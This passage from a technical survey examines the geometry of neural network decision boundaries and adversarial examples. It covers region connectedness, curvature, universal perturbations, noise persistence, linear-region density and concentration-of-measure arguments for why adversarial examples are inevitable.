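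The regions are not convex, however. A random weighted average of two images from one region stayed in it about 80 percent of the time, while averages of five or more usually fell outside it. Sampling along a path could miss a thin strip with another label, and a connected region can still be very narrow in places.

Some networks have no choice but to form connected regions. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected under these conditions:

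- no layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the input dimension
- the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, as the leaky ReLU does
- every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which almost all matrices have

The proof works backwards from the output. In the space of the last hidden layer, the points assigned to one class form an intersection of half-spaces, which is connected. Under the three conditions, the preimage of a connected set under each layer is also connected, so the class's region in input space is connected. The argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained. With a single hidden layer, the activation function doesn't have to take every real value, so the result also covers sigmoid units.

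The argument fails when a layer is wider than the input. The layer then maps input space onto a thin surface inside a larger space, and a connected set in the larger space can meet that surface in two separate places. Nguyen and colleagues give counterexamples in which the layer is only one unit wider than the input.

Their theorem doesn't explain the CaffeNet result. Ordinary ReLU units output zero for every negative input, so they aren't strictly increasing, and convolutional layers are often much wider than the input. A layer with 64 channels at the full resolution of a CIFAR-10 image has 65,536 units, while the image has only 3,072 input values. Such networks could form disconnected regions, so the 3,000 paths are an empirical finding about one trained network. Nguyen and colleagues consider forced connectedness a drawback because they see little reason to expect the best possible classifier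 to have connected regions. They recommend at least one layer wider than the input.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues measured principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 validation images. Most were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones outweighed the positive ones, so the average was below zero. Paiton and colleagues later found the same tendency in naturally trained networks.

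The strongly curved directions were largely the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the directions most common across them. Near images not used in the selection, the boundary was still much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Displayed as pictures, the leading directions look like small, localised stripe patterns.

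The subspace spanned by the first 200 shared directions also contains a disproportionate part of the adversarial changes. By chance, 200 of 3,072 dimensions should capture about √(200/3072), or 0.26, of a vector's length. The measured share was 0.25 for random noise, 0.64 for adversarial changes against LeNet, and 0.60 for those against NiN. For the difference between two photographs, it was only about 0.1. LeNet also made many more errors when noise lay inside this subspace than when noise of the same size was orthogonal to it. The line between two photographs mostly avoids these sensitive directions, which explains how the path from one to the other can be nearly straight even though the boundary is so close to both.

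That correlation doesn't show that curvature makes the network sensitive. A network that responds strongly to certain stripe patterns could have both large gradients and large second derivatives along them.

### Detecting adversarial images by the sign of the curvature

Fawzi and colleagues based a detection rule on the negative average curvature near ordinary images. When a minimal perturbation carries an image just over the boundary, the nearest boundary point stays almost the same, but the surface that bulges towards the original image curves around the altered one. The two classes have also swapped roles in F, so the average curvature changes from negative to positive.

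On CIFAR-10 the sign alone classified 97 percent of original and 96 percent of perturbed images correctly for LeNet, and 94 and 93 percent for NiN. (The table with these figures has the signs the other way round from the text and the algorithm, presumably by mistake.)

Computing every principal curvature takes too much computation for full-sized photographs. The practical version of the detector draws random directions, averages the curvature along them over all rival classes, and evaluates the derivatives at the image itself, without searching for the boundary. If the average exceeds a threshold, the algorithm flags the image as perturbed and uses the class with the highest curvature as its estimate of the original label. With the best threshold, the detector was more than 95 percent accurate on GoogLeNet. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the original label for 92 percent of perturbed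 images on GoogLeNet, 88 percent on CaffeNet and 74 percent on VGG-19.

These tests used DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, where the reversal of sign is most reliable. The detector's accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5. An attacker who can tolerate a slightly larger change can therefore easily weaken the detector. The tests also included no attack designed to evade it.

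### One change that fools a network on most images

A universal perturbation is a single change that alters a network's label for most images when added to each of them. Formally, it is a vector v of length at most ξ such that x and x + v get different labels for at least a fraction 1 − δ of images x. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) derived two sets of conditions under which small universal perturbations must exist.

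Their first theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat, or at least no farther away than a flat one would be. To simplify, they set every image's boundary distance to 1. Suppose the shortest adversarial changes for almost all images lie close to one subspace of dimension m, which captures at least 1 − η of each change's length. Then some v of length at most

√(em) / (δ(1 − η)), where e ≈ 2.718,

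alters the label of a share 1 − δ of images, either when added or when subtracted. The choice of sign is necessary because a change that pushes one class over a flat boundary pushes the other class away from it. The proof draws v at random from the subspace. Such a vector has a component of about 1/√m of its length along each image's shortest change, so a length of order √m is enough, compared with √d for ordinary noise.

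A linear classifier with ten classes satisfies this with m = 9 and η = 0. The bound is 9.9 times the boundary distance for changing half of the labels and 49 times for changing 90 percent. On CIFAR-10-sized images, the larger bound is hardly better than random noise. The bound is even looser for deep networks, where m is typically larger than the number of classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a flat model cannot fully explain why universal perturbations are so small.

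Their second theorem uses curvature instead. It requires a subspace of dimension m in which, for almost every image, a random direction has a probability of at least 1 − β of being positively curved by at least κ. This must hold throughout a neighbourhood as large as the perturbation, which is a stronger demand than curvature at a single point. The shortest adversarial changes no longer need to have anything in common. Some v then alters the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, with a length of at most

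√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

For m = 200, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 4.9 times the boundary distance, and at least a fraction 0.9 − β of images change label. Raising κ to 0.4 lowers the bound to 2.0 times that distance. As with the first circle in the two-dimensional example, a sideways move crosses the boundary because the boundary curls around the image. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) gives a similar explanation. If a circular arc bounds the decision boundary from outside along some direction, the arc limits how far away the boundary can be in that direction. Universal perturbations follow if many images share such directions.

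Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that deep networks have shared, positively curved directions, and that random vectors from the corresponding subspace work well as universal perturbations. In their survey, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues agree that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in the shared directions of high curvature.

This can be consistent with the negative average curvature near images, because the average runs over thousands of directions and the theorem requires only a subspace where the curvature has the right sign. The experiment with shared directions on LeNet doesn't show whether the curvature has that sign along those directions, because Fawzi and colleagues measured only its absolute value.

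Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contrast their account with explanations based on linearity or flat boundaries, but the two explain different things. A steep, nearly linear score explains why each image has some short adversarial change, while shared positive curvature explains why one fairly short change works for many images. The theorems give only upper bounds on the length of universal perturbations, so they don't prove that a network without shared curvature would be safe from them.

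### How much noise it takes to lose a label

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, use random noise to study curvature. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and count how many noisy copies keep the label. An input's 0.7-persistence is the largest σ up to which at least 70 percent of copies keep the label. This can be estimated with little compute by repeatedly halving an interval of noise levels, and unlike boundary distance it is not affected by rare, thin regions with other labels. A chapter of Bell's dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), reports the same measurements, so the two works count as one body of evidence.

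The table shows averages over 300 natural and 300 adversarial digits for some of the tested networks. Regularisation here means a penalty on large weights during training.

| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.89 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.09 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.61 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
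| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.36 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 98.96 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.22 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

In the larger networks, adversarial digits change label under much weaker noise than natural digits do. In the simplest networks, adversarial digits are often more stable than natural ones, because fooling these networks takes such a large change to the image.

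Bell and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs of goldfinches. The natural images were about three times as persistent as the adversarial ones on AlexNet (0.0155 against 0.0049) and about thirteen times as persistent on VGG-16 (0.0146 against 0.0011). As the noise added to an adversarial image increased, the original label sometimes returned for a while, but often a third class took over.

An input just past a flat boundary also has low persistence, so low persistence alone doesn't show that the boundary is curved. For an input at distance a from a flat boundary, at least 70 percent of noisy copies keep the label until σ reaches about 1.9a. A persistence of 0.084, the adversarial figure for the 32-channel network, corresponds to a depth of only 0.044 behind a flat boundary. The attack moved those digits by about 3.1 on average, so overshooting the boundary by 1.4 percent would produce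 the same persistence. Attacks that minimize the change overshoot by little, and natural digits are usually much farther from any boundary.

Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch image to its adversarial copy, and found that it dropped abruptly at the boundary. They took this as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class. But persistence must fall to zero at any smooth boundary, flat or curved. At a flat one, it would rise again at the same rate on the far side. A test for curvature should therefore compare points at equal distances on the two sides, which the averages for natural and adversarial images don't do.

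### The angle at which a path crosses

Bell and colleagues measured the angle between the boundary and the line joining two inputs. They found where the line crossed the boundary, scattered 5,000 points around that crossing with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, and used an attack to project each point onto the boundary. They took the direction in which the projected points varied least as the perpendicular to the boundary. Lines between two test images and lines from a test image to an adversarial one both met the boundary at a slant, though the adversarial lines came closer to a right angle. Bell and colleagues suggest that this slant is related to vulnerability.

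A flat boundary in many dimensions would produce some of this effect. In the 784 dimensions of a digit, a random line typically makes an angle of only about 2 degrees with a flat surface. The line between two digits of different classes isn't random, but most of the difference between them is unrelated to the boundary's position. The line from a digit to its adversarial example should be close to perpendicular to the boundary, because the shortest change meets the boundary at a right angle.

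### Narrow cones and broad regions

Bell and colleagues conclude from the persistence and the angles that adversarial examples arise inside cones or regions of high curvature, with natural images outside. Whether these are the pockets that the random-subspace experiments had made implausible depends on how narrow the cones are. In high dimensions, a cone can be nearly as wide as a half-space and still contain few of the directions that random noise takes.

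A half-space is a cone with a half-angle of 90 degrees, measured from its axis to its surface. Suppose the wrong labels fill a slightly narrower cone, with its tip at the boundary point nearest to the image and its axis pointing directly away from the image. In the experiments with random subspaces of one percent of the full dimension, the measured distance was at most 1.10 times the flat-boundary prediction. A cone that close must have a half-angle of at least about 89.5 degrees. With a half-angle of 85 degrees, the distance would be nearly eight times the prediction.

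The half-degree difference between the 89.5-degree cone and a half-space greatly affects how often random noise stays inside, because almost all random directions are nearly perpendicular to the axis. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction from the tip stays inside the cone about 31 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a half-space. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, the figure is about 0.035 percent. Modest noise would therefore change the label of an adversarial photograph just inside such a cone, even though a search in a random subspace would find the cone almost as easily as a half-space.

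The calculation shows that the findings are compatible, although real regions of wrong labels are surely not perfect cones and the two sets of experiments used different networks. The negative average curvature is also compatible, because many slight bends away from the image can make random noise unlikely to cross the boundary without moving the boundary far in any one direction. The cone picture would conflict with broad regions only if the cones were narrow by ordinary standards, and the persistence measurements don't require narrow cones.

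### The volume of the boundary

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured how much boundary there is in a given region of input space. A boundary with many folds has more surface than a smooth one. They used Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula, under which the volume of a thin layer around a surface is nearly proportional to the size of the surface. Their method samples random points, uses the fast gradient sign method to check whether each point is within a small distance ε of the boundary, and reports the share that are. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so this share is a lower bound.

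They mainly study generalisation, meaning accuracy on new, unaltered images, and did not measure robust accuracy. They trained networks on three image collections with different rates of dropout, which disables random units during training, and used ten random starts for each setting. In convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume around boundary points between images of different classes generally rose with dropout. The abstract's claim that boundary volume in convolutional networks is inversely proportional to accuracy is too strong, because only the volume around the training images was smallest near the best accuracy.

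Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, the volume between classes fell with dropout under one training algorithm and rose under another.

The method also detects curvature. The volume of the layer around a flat surface grows in proportion to ε, so a different growth rate is a sign of curvature. Around MNIST training images, the measured volume grew faster than ε, which Burfitt and colleagues attribute to curvature. They found that the effect weakened as the dropout rate increased.

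## How densely a network's linear regions lie near the boundary

The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and can bend only where one linear region meets another. The boundary near an image can therefore be very crumpled if the regions there are small and densely packed. Some researchers also link the density of regions to adversarial vulnerability, and argue that a network becomes robust when training moves the region edges away from the data.

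### A network with seven regions

A ReLU unit is active if its weighted sum of inputs plus a constant is positive, and inactive otherwise. As long as no unit switches, every score is a fixed linear function of the input plus a constant. Each pattern of active and inactive units that some input produces defines one region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these activation regions rather than linear regions, because two neighbouring ones can have the same linear function and so form a single linear region. For most weights, a network has nearly as many linear regions as activation regions.

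Take a network with two inputs and three hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Let the score be F = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − 0.5, where the sign of F determines the label. The units switch along the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cut the plane into seven regions. Three units could have eight on-off patterns, but h₃ can't be active alone, because two negative numbers never add up to more than 1.

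| Active units | Region | Score F | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | −0.5 | none |
| h₁ | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ − 0.5 | x₁ = 0.5 |
| h₂ | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₂ − 0.5 | x₂ = 0.5 |
| h₁, h₂ | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 |
| h₁, h₃ | x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 0.5 − x₂ | none |
| h₂, h₃ | x₁ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 0.5 − x₁ | none |
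| all three | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 0.5 | none |

The boundary runs up the line x₁ = 0.5 to (0.5, 0), then diagonally to (0, 0.5), then horizontally along x₂ = 0.5. It bends at these two points, which both lie on region edges. Four of the seven regions contain no boundary.

In this network, the input (0.3, 0.3) is 0.07 from the decision boundary and 0.28 from the nearest region edge. The input (0.6, 0.6) is closer to a region edge, at 0.14, but is harder to attack because it is 0.49 from the decision boundary.

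### Typical and maximal counts

For almost any choice of weights, a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m units has a number of linear regions equal to the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, i) for i from 0 to n. For m = 3 and n = 2, that is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Deeper networks can have far more, because a unit in a later layer switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses an edge between regions formed by earlier layers. One construction produces a sawtooth function with 2ᵏ teeth from only 3k + 4 units.

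Such constructions are fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and biases, which destroyed most of the teeth. They also proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units and the segment's length. A unit creates many edges along a line only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times, which rarely happens with random weights.

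For higher dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick bounded the average number of regions per unit volume by

(TN)ⁿ / n!

where N is the number of units, n the number of inputs, and T a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. The formula holds when N is at least n, and depth doesn't appear in it. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that in some of their experiments shallow networks even had slightly more regions than deep ones.

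On MNIST, a plane through the origin and two training digits contained roughly N²/2 regions. The number dipped slightly early in training, recovered, and never grew exponentially. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number stays this low, since training could increase T. Here, "few" also describes only the counts on lines and planes. For a network with 192 units and 784 inputs, the bound on the full input space is 2¹⁹², the number of all possible activation patterns.

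### The nearest edge as a safety margin

Hanin and Rolnick also measured how far 10,000 random inputs were from the nearest region edge in MNIST networks. The average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. They suggested this distance as a heuristic lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, since two inputs closer together than that probably share a region and so are unlikely to get different labels.

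The last step can fail, because a decision boundary can run through the middle of a region. This happens near (0.3, 0.3) in the small network, and in any linear classifier, which has only one region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the correct version. Let d_B be the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its region, and d_D the distance to the decision boundary of the region's linear function, extended beyond the region if necessary. If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact distance to the network's decision boundary. Otherwise, that distance is at least d_B.

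For ordinary networks this guarantee is very weak. With 192 units, the measured range puts the nearest region edge 0.002 to 0.008 away. In the digit network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the decision boundary was on average 1.64 away in the direction of a one-step attack, which is hundreds of times farther, though the two networks differ. In a normally trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, Croce and colleagues found that the decision boundary was nearer than the nearest region edge for only 0.02 percent of test digits. Attacks on such networks can almost always leave the image's region long before the label changes.

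### Measuring density around an image

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and Balakrishnan, 2023) computes every region edge and the decision boundary exactly, without sampling, on a chosen slice of input space. The slice is usually a bounded piece of a plane, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to higher dimensions to future research.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, use an estimate that takes less computation, which they call local complexity. They pick 25 random orthogonal directions, step a distance r forwards and backwards from the image along each, and pass the resulting 50 points through the network. At each layer they count the units that are active for some points and inactive for others, since such a unit's switching surface must pass between them. The count needs no labels. It is approximate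 for deeper layers, because earlier layers distort the neighbourhood, but it followed the same trend as exact SplineCam counts on an MNIST network.

With their usual r of 0.005, this probe is extremely local. A flat edge separates the points only if it passes within a certain distance of their centre, equal to r times the largest component of the edge's unit perpendicular along any of the 25 directions. For a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is typically about 0.0002. The smallest attack budget in the same work, an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, lets an attacker move the image by up to 1.66 in the ℓ2 norm, about 8,000 times as far. However, Humayun and colleagues report similar trends with larger neighbourhoods.

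Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a smoother quantity under the same name. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every unit's bias and compute the expected amount of region edge per unit volume at an input. The local complexity is the average of this density over the data. With one hidden layer, the density is

f(x) = Σ ‖wᵢ‖ · φ_σ(zᵢ(x))

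where wᵢ holds unit i's weights, zᵢ(x) is its weighted sum including the bias, and φ_σ is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A unit contributes most when it is about to switch and its weights are large. In the seven-region network with σ = 0.1, the density is 0.09 at (0.3, 0.3) and 0.76 at (0.6, 0.6), although the decision boundary is seven times closer to the first input.

### Regions that move during training

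Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity over very long training runs and found up to three stages. Local complexity often fell at first, then rose around both training and test images until the network fitted its training data, and finally fell again. They call the last stage region migration because SplineCam pictures of it show region edges gathering near the decision boundary.

The clearest measurements come from a fully connected MNIST network with four layers of width 200, initialised at eight times the usual scale. After 95,381 training steps, its linear regions were about three times as dense near the decision boundary as away from it. Two small squares near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same size away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

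Robustness rose at around the same stage. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then brings the image back within the budget. A similar MNIST network with ordinary initialisation, trained on 1,000 digits for 100,000 steps, began to resist the attack after about 10,000 steps, at about the same time as the final fall in local complexity began. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 also began to gain robust accuracy after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 it was nearly as accurate under attack as on ordinary test images. Humayun and colleagues saw the same order of events in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and in a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare, which they attacked through its token embeddings.

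The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because Paiton and colleagues' naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks lost all their accuracy to changes of ℓ2 length 0.5, well under the length that even the smallest PGD budget allows. One possible reason for the difference is batch normalisation, which Humayun and colleagues left out. It rescales each unit's weighted sum to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images, and this tends to place the unit's switching surface close to the data. When they added it to the convolutional network and the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the late gain in robustness disappeared or came much later. They note that nearly all modern high-performing networks use batch normalisation, so the late gain may be rare in practice.

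The attack could also have missed adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues used budgets up to 0.20, but outside MNIST they took only ten steps of 0.0156, which can move a pixel value by at most 0.156 from the starting point. More seriously, PGD relies on the gradient, and late in training the score becomes nearly constant around the data. In the seven-region network the score is exactly constant around (0.6, 0.6), so a gradient attack started there has no direction to follow, even though the boundary is 0.49 away. Humayun and colleagues did report that accuracy also rose under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. This makes it less likely that the whole effect is an artefact, but they don't report the check for every network.

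Patel and Montúfar reproduced the main pattern in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Late in training, local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. They found similar trends on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette but call these results limited, because fully connected networks perform poorly on such images and estimating local complexity there takes a lot of computation.

The effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is less settled. In Patel and Montúfar's two-layer networks, more weight decay seemed to make the fall happen earlier. Humayun and colleagues report that weight decay delayed the gain in robustness on MNIST and could either promote or hinder region migration.

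### Why fewer edges might mean more robustness

Humayun and colleagues say they lack a theoretical explanation for the stages. Patel and Montúfar offer part of one by relating local complexity to the average length of the score's gradient over the data, which they call total variation. Their argument runs as follows:

- The score's gradient at an input is at most the combined gradients of the units in any one layer, multiplied by the most that the later layers can amplify a change.
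- Large unit gradients also increase local complexity, because the density of edges depends on them.
- Low local complexity therefore limits total variation, provided the later layers don't amplify too much.

With weights initialised at twice the usual scale, local complexity and total variation fell together late in training. With the usual initialisation, total variation sometimes rose while local complexity fell, but robustness still improved. Patel and Montúfar attribute the rise to greater amplification in the later layers. Their bound has a condition on amplification, so the rise doesn't contradict it, but a shrinking gradient can't explain the improved robustness in those runs.

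Total variation is an imperfect guide to boundary distance. If the last layer's weights and bias all double, the gradient and the score both double, but the boundary does not move. Patel and Montúfar prove that a low enough total variation rules out adversarial examples near a confidently classified input, but only for networks with one-dimensional input. When the input has thousands of dimensions, a small average gradient over the data does not rule out a steep slope just off the data.

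### Moving the edges without moving the boundary

Linear regions can be denser near the boundary without the boundary being closer to the data, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose one class sits at 0 and the other at 1. A linear score that rises from −1 to 1 between them has no region edges and changes sign at 0.5. A second score stays at −1 up to 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at 0.6, and stays there. It has two edges, both close to the boundary, and is flat around the data, much like the networks at the end of region migration. Its boundary is also at 0.5, so the same input changes flip both classifiers' predictions.

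This is why the association between region migration and robustness can't show whether one causes the other. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found denser regions on the way to adversarial images, but that is also only a correlation. Humayun and colleagues did vary batch normalisation, network size and the amount of data, but each of these affects much more than the regions.

Training for robustness can also leave fewer region edges near the data, whether or not the method targets them. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) examined networks from several robust training methods and found that a large share of their ReLU units provably never switch under the permitted changes to an image.

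### Training that enlarges the regions

Croce and colleagues intervened on the regions directly. During training, they added this penalty for each image:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

The first term pushes region edges away until they are at least γ_B from the image. The second pushes the decision boundary away until it is at least γ_D from the image, counting the distance d_D as negative if the image is on the wrong side. In practice, each term averages over several of the nearest edges or boundaries, so that each update moves more than one.

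The table shows results for convolutional networks, in percent. The attack column gives the share of test images that the network misclassified either before or after an attack. The last column also includes images for which no method could rule out a successful attack. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Data and training | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Error not ruled out |
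|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.91 | 74.0 | 100 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.82 | 3.0 | 100 |
| MNIST, region penalty | 1.65 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, both | 1.19 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 24.63 | 91.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 27.04 | 52.5 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, region penalty | 34.61 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 35.38 | 47.9 | 54.2 |

The penalty greatly reduced errors under attack, though by less than adversarial training did. Its special advantage was that it made robustness faster to prove. An exact solver must check both states of every unit that might switch within the perturbation budget, so moving the regions' edges farther from an input leaves fewer cases to check. For 1,000 MNIST digits, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes on a normally trained network and 35 to 79 minutes on networks trained with the penalty.

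The penalty also pushes the decision boundary away from the data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the linear regions. Croce and colleagues therefore trained more networks with only the penalty's decision-boundary term and compared average ℓ2 distances to the decision boundary. The true average lies between a proven lower bound and the distance at which an attack succeeds.

| Data and network | Full penalty | Boundary term only |
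|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.69 to 1.69 | 0.35 to 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.48 to 1.48 | 0.20 to 1.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.68 to 1.18 | 0.13 to 1.15 |
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 0.69 to 0.69 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

Enlarging the regions raised the proven bound every time, but Croce and colleagues saw no clear advantage in the attack distances. On the digit and clothing datasets, the range from proven bound to attack distance with the region term overlaps the range without it, so the boundary may not have moved at all. On traffic signs, the proven distance with the full penalty exceeds the distance at which attacks succeeded without the region term, so the boundary was farther away on average.

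That is the best evidence here that enlarging regions can increase robustness itself, but it comes from one dataset and two small fully connected architectures. The region term can also make units less sensitive to the input, because the distance to a unit's edge is its weighted sum divided by the length of that sum's gradient. This lower sensitivity could move the decision boundary away even if the number of regions hardly mattered.

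## Why most points lie near any sizeable error region

In 2018, several groups of researchers proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that depends little on the trained network's properties, such as its linearity, curvature or linear regions. In many high-dimensional spaces, most of the data lies close to any region that holds a non-negligible share of it. If a classifier's errors form such a region, most inputs have an error nearby, whatever shape the decision boundary has.

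### How fast a set grows

The ε-expansion of a set A is the set of all points within distance ε of A. If A is a classifier's error region, its ε-expansion contains the inputs the classifier already gets wrong and those an attacker can turn into errors by moving them at most ε. Robustness therefore depends on how much probability the error region gains as it expands.

The concentration function α gives the slowest possible gain for large sets. Write μ(A) for the probability of A and A_b for its b-expansion. Then

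α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(A_b) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }

α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than b away from a set containing at least half of the probability. A space is concentrated if α(b) is close to zero for some b much smaller than the typical distance between two points.

In a standard Gaussian distribution, every coordinate is an independent normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mathematicians found the exact answer for this case in the 1970s. Their result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, is

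μ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) + ε)

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The two sides are equal when A is a half-space, so half-spaces expand most slowly among all sets of a given probability. It follows that α(b) = Φ(−b), which is 2.3 percent at b = 2 and 0.1 percent at b = 3, in any number of dimensions.

Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of them. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, at least half of points lie within 2.33 of a misclassified point, and at least 99 percent lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions n, but a typical point has length of about √n, which is 55 here, so the distances become smaller relative to the data as n grows.

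| Number of input values | Typical length of a point | 2.33 as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 74% |
| 784 | 28 | 8.3% |
| 3,072 | 55 | 4.2% |
| 150,528 | 388 | 0.6% |

Error regions of other shapes are even closer to most points. Suppose, for instance, that the errors are all points more than 57.07 from the origin, which again make up 1 percent of the distribution in 3,072 dimensions. Random points' distances from the origin have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the median point, at a distance of 55.4, is 1.65 from the nearest error.

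### The premises of the inevitability argument

The argument that adversarial examples are inevitable has three premises:

1. The data distribution is concentrated, so α(b₁) and α(b₂) are small for some modest distances b₁ and b₂.
2. The error region has a probability greater than α(b₁).
3. The attacker's budget is at least b₁ + b₂.

So at least a share 1 − α(b₂) of all inputs lie within the perturbation budget of a misclassified input. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody prove this in two steps in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*.

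The first step shows that expanding the error region by b₁ covers more than half of the probability. Suppose it didn't. Then the points left outside would have at least half of the probability, so expanding them by b₁ would cover at least 1 − α(b₁). The error region has probability greater than α(b₁), so it would overlap this second expansion, and some error would lie within b₁ of a point left outside. This is a contradiction, because every point left outside is more than b₁ from any error. The second step expands the region by another b₂. Since the region already has more than half of the probability, this leaves out at most α(b₂).

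The proof uses only the classifier's error rate, and lowering that rate helps surprisingly little. Under a standard Gaussian, at least half of the points lie within 2.33 of an error when the error rate is 1 percent, within 4.75 when it is one in a million, and within 6.0 when it is one in a billion. If the classifier makes no errors, the second premise fails and the argument doesn't apply.

A variant of the argument also applies to perfect classifiers. If the attacker only has to change the label, the target region is all inputs with a different label. When no label covers more than half of the data, that region already has at least half of the probability, so only the second step is needed.

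Four theorems apply these ideas to different kinds of data.

| Data | Region the attacker must reach | Can a perfect classifier escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on two concentric spheres | Errors | Yes |
| Images from a smooth generator | Any other label | No |
| Any concentrated space | Errors | Yes |
| Classes with bounded density on the cube | Any label but the true one | No |

### Two concentric spheres

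Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere an input is on. A rule that compares the input's distance from the centre with 1.15 never makes a mistake.

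With n = 500, a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, labelled 20 million new points without an error. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the attack stayed on the sphere, every adversarial example it found was a possible data point.

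Among error regions of a given probability on the inner sphere, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1 percent, this is 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600,000.

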